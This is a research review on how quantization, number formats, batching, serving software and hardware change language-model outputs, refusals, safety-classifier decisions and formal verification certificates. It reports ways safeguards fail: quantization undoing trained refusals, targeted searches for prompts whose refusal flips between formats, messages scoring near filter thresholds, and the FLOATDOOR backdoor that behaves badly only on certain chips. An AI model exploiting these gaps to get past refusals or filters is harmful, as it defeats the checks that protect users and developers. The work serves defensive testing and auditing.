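| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, unlearned: BF16 / 8-bit / 4-bit | MMLU, unlearned: BF16 / 4-bit |
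|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6% | 28.0 / 27.7 / 27.5% | 57.1 / 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 26.3 / 26.6 / 25.2% | 60.6 / 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 27.1 / 27.1 / 25.6% | 68.9 / 65.1% |

The hazardous knowledge did not come back in any of the three models. It is less clear that the method was the reason, because the team did not quantize models unlearned by other methods for comparison. The most relevant alternative is RMU, which also disrupts internal activations. When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to the books, quantization raised the verbatim score from 14.2 to 50.5, so disrupting activations is not enough to prevent recovery. However, that RMU model was a poor example of the method, because at full precision it had also lost all the knowledge it was meant to keep. Multiple-choice scores near chance also don't rule out that the 4-bit model would reveal something useful in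 a free-form answer.

### Whether refusal training is equally fragile

Refusal training also modifies a finished model, so the same rounding could in principle erase its effect. The closest evidence is another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions from a benchmark about 200 famous people. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 after 4-bit quantization, which undid about 43% of the training's effect. On adversarial questions, designed to get around the training, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2 and then rose to 66.9, so quantization undid about 75% of the effect.

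That is a measured loss of trained refusals, but the refusals concerned harmless facts about celebrities. The same loss may occur for harmful requests, but this is an inference that tests of ordinary chat models only partly support. If rounding simply restored the model from before safety training, 4-bit copies should consistently refuse less. Some do, but Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B refused more, and Reflection's Beam hardly changed. Full safety training may move the weights further than unlearning does, or in ways that better survive coarse rounding.

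A researcher could check whether rounding restores the model from before safety training by quantizing the earlier and later models with the same steps and counting the weights that end up equal. If it does, the earlier model should also answer the prompts that the 4-bit assistant stops refusing. The cases most like unlearning are small patches, such as a brief fine-tuning run at a low learning rate to block one newly discovered jailbreak. A developer who releases such a patch should repeat the jailbreak test on the 4-bit file, even if the 8-bit file passes.

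## Experiments that keep the weights and change how the model is served

A trained model's answers can also change when its weights stay the same but the batch size, chips, serving software or 16-bit arithmetic format changes. Researchers study this by sending the same prompts to the same weights on two or more setups. They nearly always use greedy decoding, which picks the top-scoring token at every step, so that random sampling can't explain a difference.

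### One model on twelve setups

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. The table gives standard deviations across the twelve setups on two sets of mathematics problems.

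| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024, in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Accuracy on MATH500, in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Answer length on AIME 2024 in BF16, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 211 |
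| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 | 119 |

The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The length of its answers varied more strikingly, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem. The chat models' answers couldn't have varied nearly as much in length, because the team capped them at 2,048 tokens and let the reasoning models continue to 32,768.

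Chat models also gave different texts on different setups. In BF16, at least two of the twelve texts differed on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems for the Qwen reasoning model and on 90.2% for the Qwen chat model. The main difference between the two kinds of model is how much text follows the first change. For the reasoning model, that change came at token 65 on average, often with thousands of tokens still to come. The model may then try another method, make a mistake, or notice one it would otherwise have missed. Reasoning models also often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, which put "have" slightly ahead.

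Higher precision helps with long outputs only if it keeps them from diverging at all. In FP16, the probability of the top token varied about a seventh as much as in BF16, close to the eightfold difference in their unit roundoffs. But both reasoning models' outputs still diverged on every AIME problem. For the Qwen model, the first difference came at token 430 on average instead of token 46, which still left plenty of text in which the final answer could change. The Llama reasoning model's accuracy on AIME varied more in FP16 than in BF16. In FP32, almost no AIME outputs diverged.

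Averages over many sampled answers were much steadier. Yuan and colleagues also had the models answer each AIME problem 64 times with random sampling. Across six setups, the Qwen reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 points in FP32. On MATH500, with only four answers per problem, BF16 averages varied more than FP32 averages in all four models, but by 0.6 points at most. A change of setup therefore seems to act like a new draw from the same range of possible answers, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one without making the model worse at mathematics.

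### Which tokens are exposed

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary. The study ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, with 50 runs per configuration and other questions in the batch. Most probabilities barely changed. Only those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, although the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability.

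The reason lies in how software turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens compete, and the first leads by g in logits, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and a small change in g changes p by about

p × (1 − p) × change in g

If a change of setup moves g by 0.1, the probability changes by 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but by only 0.1 points at p = 0.99. Rounding therefore has little effect on whether the model begins a refusal when it is nearly certain to do so, but it can change the outcome when the model is evenly split between refusing and complying.

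The variation was about the same in all four models and on all four chips, and similar in versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how exposed they are mainly because some write longer answers or more often give nearly equal probabilities to the likeliest next tokens. If so, a developer could estimate a model's exposure from the token probabilities of a single run.

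The evidence on batch size is mixed. Fu and colleagues tested batch sizes from 2 to 16 and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues usually found slightly less variation at 32 than at 8. Both results may be right, because Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on one chip, while Yuan and colleagues compared different chips and chip counts. But they don't show which batch size is safest in general.

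Switching between BF16 and FP16 also changes answers at near-ties. An operator may switch without noticing, because a library default or configuration flag can set the format. If the published weights are in BF16, converting them to FP16 changes only those smaller than about 0.000008, so nearly all the difference in answers comes from the arithmetic. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on identical hardware for six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and task.

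For TinyLlama, the smallest of the six, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed. At the first differing token, the two highest logits were typically 0.00001 apart, and in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly equal in BF16. Where the answers agreed, the gap was typically 5.9.

### Different text, same conclusion

Two answers can differ in wording and still lead to the same result. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write short programs in both formats. Only 26.2% of the answers matched token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when the team ran the programs against tests. The format mattered more in mathematics, where one slip in a calculation is enough to make the final answer wrong. On school problems, 19% of the same model's final answers changed between right and wrong.

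Xu and Chen (October 2026) tested whether findings from their study, *What Does a Harness Repair?*, hold on a different GPU. The study compares how well small language models score when prompted in different ways, for example with their reasoning switched off or cut short. Xu and Chen ran one 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with the same software, requests and questions. The generated tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, but all nine findings they rechecked held, and no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

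They also calculated 95% intervals for 54 differences in accuracy between the two GPUs. Two of these excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about 2.7, so there is no sign that either GPU made the model more accurate.

The server ran in batch-invariant mode throughout, but this mode only prevents a request's batch from affecting its output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that results from batch-invariant kernels still depend on the GPU's architecture. Most outputs differed between Xu and Chen's two GPUs even though the GPUs share an architecture.

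The nine findings are a favourable case because they rest on averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and single answers were less stable. Xu and Chen also compared runs of a related model on the two kinds of GPU, using 799 multiple-choice questions. The answers their software extracted from the model's text matched on 79.7% of the questions, and their correctness matched on 92.2%. The runs came from separate studies, and Xu and Chen did not test whether the GPU caused the difference. Another model's answers matched on all 799 questions across two studies that used the same kind of GPU.

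As with quantized copies, a refusal rate can therefore hold on a new setup while the fix for one particular jailbreak fails.

### Differences that are not rounding

Changing the serving software can alter much more than the rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with five serving programs and a reference library on an H100. They kept the weights, FP16 format and prompts the same and used a batch size of one throughout. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on school mathematics ranged from 61.9% with the program Ollama to 78.5% with the reference library.

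Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Turning off the penalty raised accuracy by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. Another program, LMDeploy, also added the token. The reference library and the three remaining programs were within 0.24 points of each other on this test, and within 2.6 points (five questions) on a harder, 198-question science test.

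Pape and colleagues also found numerical causes. One is that servers often reuse stored results for the beginning of a prompt to save computation, which changes how the sums are split. Turning off this reuse raised one model's science score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in another program. Another cause is how programs break exact ties between tokens. PyTorch chooses the token with the lowest number, but in LMDeploy the choice depended on which part of the chip finished first. None of these causes raised or lowered scores consistently.

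In a safety test, jailbreak success against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between the programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. The same hidden defaults may explain this variation, but Pape and colleagues traced causes only on the mathematics and science tests. A developer who sees refusals change on a new server should therefore first check that the model receives the same tokens and that the software doesn't alter the model's logits.

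### Batch size and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) is the most direct test of whether batching changes refusals. It combines four experiments, mostly on small models, which run the same prompts under different batch conditions with greedy decoding and compare the labels on the answers.

The first experiment tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias. Kadadekar added questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness as a control, because a change in batch size might disturb all answers equally. Each row of the results compared one prompt across conditions. Automated labels changed on 0.51% of the safety rows and 0.14% of the control rows.

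Labelling errors may account for most of the apparent extra effect of batching on safety answers. Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate answers and found that only 17 had really changed. In most of the others, the model had worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for the control questions. No second reader checked the review, and 17 events are few. If we treat them as independent, a rough 95% interval for the rate is 0.09% to 0.26%.

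The second experiment extended the comparison to 15 models and found that safety labels did not generally change more often than control labels. They changed 0.94 times as often. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 2.39%, and the type of safety training did not detectably explain the differences. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is expected, since a label can't change unless the text does. The true rates are probably lower, because nobody corrected the automated labels by hand, and nearly three quarters of the changes reviewed in the first experiment were false.

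**The third experiment** tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first experiment. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Still, the finding agrees with Cankaya's experiments, where the content of neighbouring requests never changed a result.

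The direction of the flips varied between experiments. In the third experiment, 28 of 31 flips went from refusal to compliance. Across the 15 models, 81 flips went from refusal to compliance and 159 went from compliance to refusal. Batching therefore doesn't seem to weaken refusals in general, though it may weaken them in a particular model.

**The fourth experiment** tested whether batch-dependent arithmetic caused the label flips. Kadadekar took 55 rows whose labels had changed in the first experiment and ran them again on an H100, once with the standard version of the serving program vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels. The standard version reproduced 22 of the 55 flips. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips. The other 33 did not recur on the standard version, so a list of prompts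 that flip on one server may not reliably predict which prompts flip on another.

None of the four experiments tested large models or random sampling. The fourth experiment and the one on neighbouring requests both used FP16 weights. BF16 has eight times the unit roundoff of FP16 and produced more diverging texts in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so flips may be more common on the many servers that use BF16.

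### How many prompts a test needs

Flips this rare are easy to miss. The formula for the chance of at least one changed token in a long answer also applies to prompts. If a fraction p of them flip between two setups, independently of each other, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.16%, n is about 1,870. A test with 100 harmful prompts would have a 15% chance of showing a flip, and a test with 500 would have a 55% chance. If the true rate is at the upper end of the interval above, n is about 1,200, and if it is at the lower end, n is about 3,200. For the most fragile of the 15 models, which has a rate of 2.39%, n is about 124.

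A single flip shows that flips occur, but not how often. A developer would need about 24,500 prompts, each run on both setups, to estimate a rate of 0.16% to within 0.05 percentage points. Someone would also have to read the answers whose labels changed, since most of the label changes in Kadadekar's sample were false alarms.

These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the ones that users send, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a targeted search can find prompts on which the BF16 and FP16 copies of a model disagree about refusing. This is compatible with a flip rate of 0.16%, because such a search looks for rare prompts that barely affect an average. The average is the more useful figure for ordinary customers, but a low one shouldn't reassure a developer concerned about attackers, because it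 doesn't limit how many such prompts they can find.

### Filters and other classifiers

Many AI services supplement the model's refusals with a separate classifier that reads each prompt or answer and blocks it if its harmfulness score exceeds a threshold. The classifier produces one result instead of a long text, so a small error can't grow from token to token, but it can still change the result.

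In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (October 2026), Kasa, Kasa and Negi trained 180 small text classifiers to recognize sentiment, emotion or news topic, and used the 158 that did more than slightly better than guessing. In FP32, changing only the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved no probability by more than 0.00001. In BF16, the same kind of change moved a probability by as much as 0.567.

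Labels changed mainly where the two leading classes were close. Kasa and colleagues express this as a guarantee. Let m be the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes on the first setup, and let D be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. As with the gap between two logits, the label is certain to stay the same if

m > 2D

For example, suppose a filter gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60 and "harmless" 0.40, so m = 0.20. If a new setup changes these to 0.53 and 0.47, D is 0.07 and the label stays "harmful".

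The guarantee covers only the top label, while filters often use a stricter threshold. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0.90. If a message scores 0.92 on one setup and 0.89 on another, the top label is "harmful" both times, but the second setup lets the message through. A developer who compares only the top labels would miss this, so scores near the threshold need checking on the setup that will run the filter.

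The effect of lower precision also depends on the classifier's design. Kasa and colleagues switched classifiers from FP32 to BF16 while processing one text at a time. No labels changed for a conventional classifier, which computes a score for each class. About 1% changed for a "fully generative" classifier, which compares how probable the whole text would be under each class. This classifier adds up a score for every token, so rounding errors can grow with the length of the text.

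Eight-bit arithmetic can let one user's text affect another's result. Some servers convert activations to INT8 with a step size based on the largest value in the batch, so an outlier in one text can make another text's small activations round to zero. In batches of 256, changing the other texts altered about 3.7% of the fully generative classifiers' labels. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, changing the other texts while keeping the batch shape fixed left the results identical to the bit.

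The largest effect came from filler tokens rather than rounding. Servers add these tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, an early language model, the filler went on the left and moved each real word to a later position, which changed the model's input. Changing the amount of filler changed about one label in five in these classifiers and none in those built on BERT, where the filler went on the right. Two newer pretrained models were also unaffected. One of them had filler on the left, but its position encoding depends only on the distance between words, which the filler doesn't change.

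None of these classifiers was a safety filter, and most of the test texts were easy to classify. Messages written to get past a filter would probably score closer to the threshold, where the same numerical change would alter more decisions.

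## What formal verification proves about a deployed network

Formal verification aims to cover every input in a region, including the rare ones that an attacker would search for, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. For a classifier, the usual property to verify is robustness, which means that every input within a certain distance of a given input x gets the same class as x. A program called a verifier tries to prove this from the network's weights. However, the proof is about a mathematical function, while the deployed network is a program that rounds its numbers.

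### A proof for a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden values, and a score for each of two classes, A and B:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score A = h₁ + h₂

score B = h₁ − h₂

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, score A is 2 and score B is 1, so the network chooses class A. A verifier can use interval bounds to check whether small changes to the inputs can change the class. It works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step and passes both to the next.

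| | Each input moves by up to 0.1 | Each input moves by up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Score A | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Score B | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

With movements of up to 0.1, the lowest score for A is above the highest score for B, which proves that the class can't change. With movements of up to 0.15, the class still can't change, but the proof fails because the ranges overlap. They overlap because interval bounds ignore that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. As long as x₁ is larger than x₂, the formulas simplify to A = 2x₁ and B = 2x₂, so the class stays the same for any movement below 0.25.

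A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it also proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Interval bounds are incomplete. Complete verifiers are slower but can certify regions that reach almost to the boundary between two classes.

### Three versions of one network

Suppose a complete verifier certifies the tiny network for movements of up to 0.249. The most dangerous inputs are x₁ = 0.751 and x₂ = 0.749. The margin, the gap between the two scores, depends on the version of the network.

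The ideal network computes with real numbers and never rounds. Its scores are 1.502 and 1.498, so the margin is 0.004 and the certificate is correct.

The verifier computes with its own version of the network, usually in FP64. To save time, verifiers also tend to merge layers, here by computing A directly as 2x₁. The merged formula gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but it skips additions that the deployed network performs, along with their rounding errors.

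Suppose the deployed network runs on a chip that reads inputs in FP32 and stores each layer's results in BF16. The BF16 numbers on either side of 1.5 are 1.4922 and 1.5078, so if the top two class scores are both within 0.0039 of 1.5, they both round to 1.5. The margin between them is then zero, and the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) argues that a specification has to name the arithmetic as well as the network. A property that holds for the real-number version of a network might not hold in FP32, and one that holds in FP32 might not hold in 8-bit integers.

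*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* describes verifiers that output a certificate for a separate program to check. This can catch a verifier's numerical mistakes, but a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic still describes only the ideal network.

### Certificates that rounding makes false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a complete verifier's certificates can be false for real software. In the ideal network, the smallest margin in the region around an input changes continuously as the input changes. This margin is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so for any given rounding error, there is an input where the margin is positive but smaller than that error. The ideal network is robust at that input and a complete verifier should certify it, but the deployed network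 may still choose another class within the region.

They tested this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on one classifier for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 32 certified images from each dataset and five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image inside the certified region that the software classified differently from the certified image. All five implementations had failures. The Winograd method, a fast way to compute convolutions with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

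Jia and Rinard altered the original images until they lay at the limit of what the verifier could certify, so the 82 cases do not give a failure rate for ordinary images. The search also missed some failures, partly because the verifier ran out of time. The 82 cases still refute the guarantee, which was supposed to hold for every input.

The loose bounds of an incomplete verifier give it some accidental protection, because they keep it from certifying inputs so close to the limit. One such verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the altered ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined whether developers can rely on this protection. It used an incomplete certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct, so a false certificate could come only from rounding in the deployed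 network.

Murray found false certificates for all three FP32 image models tested, but only for regions with a radius of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates. Murray then altered the three models' weights to make rounding errors much larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified most of the same test images, but at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the three models' certificates were false. Loose bounds therefore protected ordinary models in practice, but not against someone who could choose the weights.

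### When the order of addition can change

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) shows why the deployed result can still fall outside them. Its example adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in FP64, where whole numbers above 2⁵³ are two apart. This is the FP64 counterpart of adding 256, 1 and 1 in BF16.

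| Order of addition | FP64 result | Exact sum | Bounds with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

All the bounds in the last column contain the exact sum. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the chip adds them last, the chip's result of 2⁵³ lies outside the verifier's bounds.

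In 2025, Szász's research group proved a general version of this for interval analysis and its variants. Even if a verifier's bounds correctly contain the network's exact output, they are not guaranteed to contain the deployed output when the deployed program may add numbers in a different order or use a different precision than the verifier did. The verifier's method can't rule out a difference between the two outputs, though the theorem doesn't prove that they differ for every network.

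The group also argued that bounds for the deployed output are much harder to compute. A simple count suggests why. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition changes nothing, so the number of different ways to add n numbers is

1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3)

There are 3 ways to add three numbers, about 34 million for ten, and 8 × 10²¹ for twenty, and sums in real networks often have thousands of terms. A verifier can't try them all. It can instead use the worst-case bound on sums, which holds for every order but is usually far too loose.

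The group tested several well-known verifiers, and all of them failed on networks designed to expose the problem. The experiment therefore does not measure how often certificates fail for ordinary networks.

### Bounds and margins that allow for rounding

Outward rounding makes a verifier's result about the ideal network trustworthy. To cover the deployed network too, the verifier has to add the largest error each operation on the chip could introduce. Jia and Rinard point out that this guarantee depends on the implementation, so switching to Winograd convolutions or a BF16 accelerator can invalidate it. They recommend that verifier developers state which implementations their results cover.

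Verifiers that allow for the error in every operation can also end up certifying very little. Murray ran one such verifier, GPUPoly, on five image models in FP32. On one model for pictures of clothing, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 49.43% to 0.02% when GPUPoly accounted for FP32 rounding. Three other models had nearly the same result, and only the simplest, for handwritten digits, kept most of its certificates (90.46%, down from 97.09%). In February 2026, Szász reported two new verifiers that account for changes in the order of addition, but the publication was still in preparation.

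A developer might instead prove robustness for a distance of 0.1 and promise it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the safety margin has no proven relation to the rounding error. Murray's method provides that relation. It certifies an input only if

margin − L × ε − E > 0

The margin is the one the deployed network computes at the input, ε is the radius of the region, and L is the most the ideal margin can change per unit of distance. E bounds the total effect of rounding, both at the input and at the worst point in the region.

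In the tiny network, the margin at the starting point is 1 and L is 2.83. A radius of 0.3 leaves 1 − (2.83 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15 for rounding, and a radius of 0.35 leaves only about 0.01. If E were 0.02, the method would certify the first region but not the second, even though the ideal network is robust in both.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's method certified in FP32. The last column uses extra measurements from running the same model in FP64, which allow a smaller E.

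| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for FP32 rounding | With FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

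Allowing for rounding lowered certification results by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five models and by 27.2 on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in a network, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the radius the method has to certify. Network size does not explain the larger drop, because the 62-class character model has the same design and lost only 1.2 points. The method also rejected every false certificate Murray had found, including those for the altered models.

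Murray's bound holds for any order of addition, so it avoids the problem Szász describes as long as each operation follows the standard rounding rules. It doesn't cover fused operations or hardware-specific kernels, so matrix units that cut off low bits, as NVIDIA's do, need their own analysis.

Lower precision is a bigger obstacle. In FP16, neither Murray's method nor the comparison verifier certified anything. Like the worst-case bound on sums, Murray's bound becomes useless once the number of terms times the unit roundoff reaches 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, this product is already 1.5 in FP16. Murray suggests that a method that accounted for FP32 running totals could make certification possible at lower precision.

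### Verifying the program that runs

Another option is to fix the order in which the deployed program adds numbers, so that the verifier can analyse exactly the same calculation. *TAO (2025)* mentions libraries that do this with some loss of speed. Even with the order fixed, the verifier still has to account for rounding.

That is hard even for short programs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their hidden values:

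SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result, but in FP32, x = 15 gives 0.9375 and x = 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The team then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest a network of 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3% and no verdict in the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field needs better support from programming-language research.

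Integer arithmetic removes part of the difficulty. Integers add exactly in any order unless the total overflows, so a verifier can analyse the quantized network bit for bit. But Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than verifying an ideal network with the common max(0, x) activation. That problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check. In practice, quantized networks are harder to verify because rounding turns the smooth pieces of each function into a huge number of small steps. The team's improvements made verification up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools, though only for small networks.

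If a network has few inputs, a developer can avoid proofs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization (2021)* proposes rounding the inputs to a limited set of values and running every combination on the deployed implementation. With 256 values for each of two inputs, the tiny network would need 65,536 runs, while a 784-pixel image would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Exhaustive testing gives an exact result for the setup tested, provided that the setup always gives the same answer for the same input.

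Researchers have also tried to prove that quantization leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents a method that guarantees the same classes as the original network and needs 3.8 times less computation on average. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision that keeps the same class ranked first, even if the scores change. Such a guarantee is closer to what a safety test needs than a limit on the average error. According to Murray, however, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's comparison assumes exact arithmetic for both networks, so it does not cover the chip's rounding.

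None of these methods proves that a language model refuses harmful requests. Robustness can be defined precisely using numerical distance from an input, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Murray notes that certification has reached models with a billion parameters, but those proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

### Models from untrusted sources

*FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can deliberately alter a language model so that it behaves well on one kind of chip and badly on another. The low flip rates measured in unaltered models aren't evidence against this, because they describe accidental rounding differences. If a developer doesn't trust the source of a model, a clean test on one platform can't rule out harmful behaviour on another, however many prompts the test contains. The operator has to test the model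 on the platform that will serve it, and repeat the test after moving it to different hardware.

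## Audits and incident reports from systems in use

Most people use a language model through a provider's API and can't see the provider's chips, serving software or number format. If the developer has published the model's weights, though, an outsider can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Providers can also investigate their own systems, and a few have done so after customers complained and published their findings.

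### Comparing a provider's answers with a trusted copy's

One mismatched answer proves little, because services usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers at once. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the provider and a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution.

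The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. The simple one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. Then

distance = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two of the provider's answers match at 15 positions on average, two of the trusted copy's answers at 12, and one answer from each at 10. The distance is 15 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 7. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The auditor can find out how large a distance chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

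In trials on models with known changes, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can recognize its text. The test was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32, so it mostly misses the smallest numerical changes.

In summer 2024 the team audited 31 endpoints, each a single model as served by one provider, across nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning their answers differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 version of Meta's weights.

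| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio, DeepInfra and Together.ai | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The providers could have failed without quantizing their models, because watermarking, further fine-tuning or a mistake in the decoding settings would also change the distribution. Perplexity's answers, for example, were less varied than the trusted copy's, which a lower sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) would explain. One of its endpoints was as far from Meta's weights as Llama 3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the team's trials, swapping the model was much easier to detect than quantizing it, so a distance that large suggests more than quantization. A faulty chip could also be responsible, since it can return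 wrong numbers without reporting an error (silent data corruption), and an outsider would see only changed answers.

Only two of the nine companies disclosed a change that could alter the output distribution. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for prompts with similar meanings and does not change the arithmetic. Together AI mentioned quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed, so a pass does not prove that an endpoint runs at full precision. Liang co-founded Together AI, but did this work at Stanford and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

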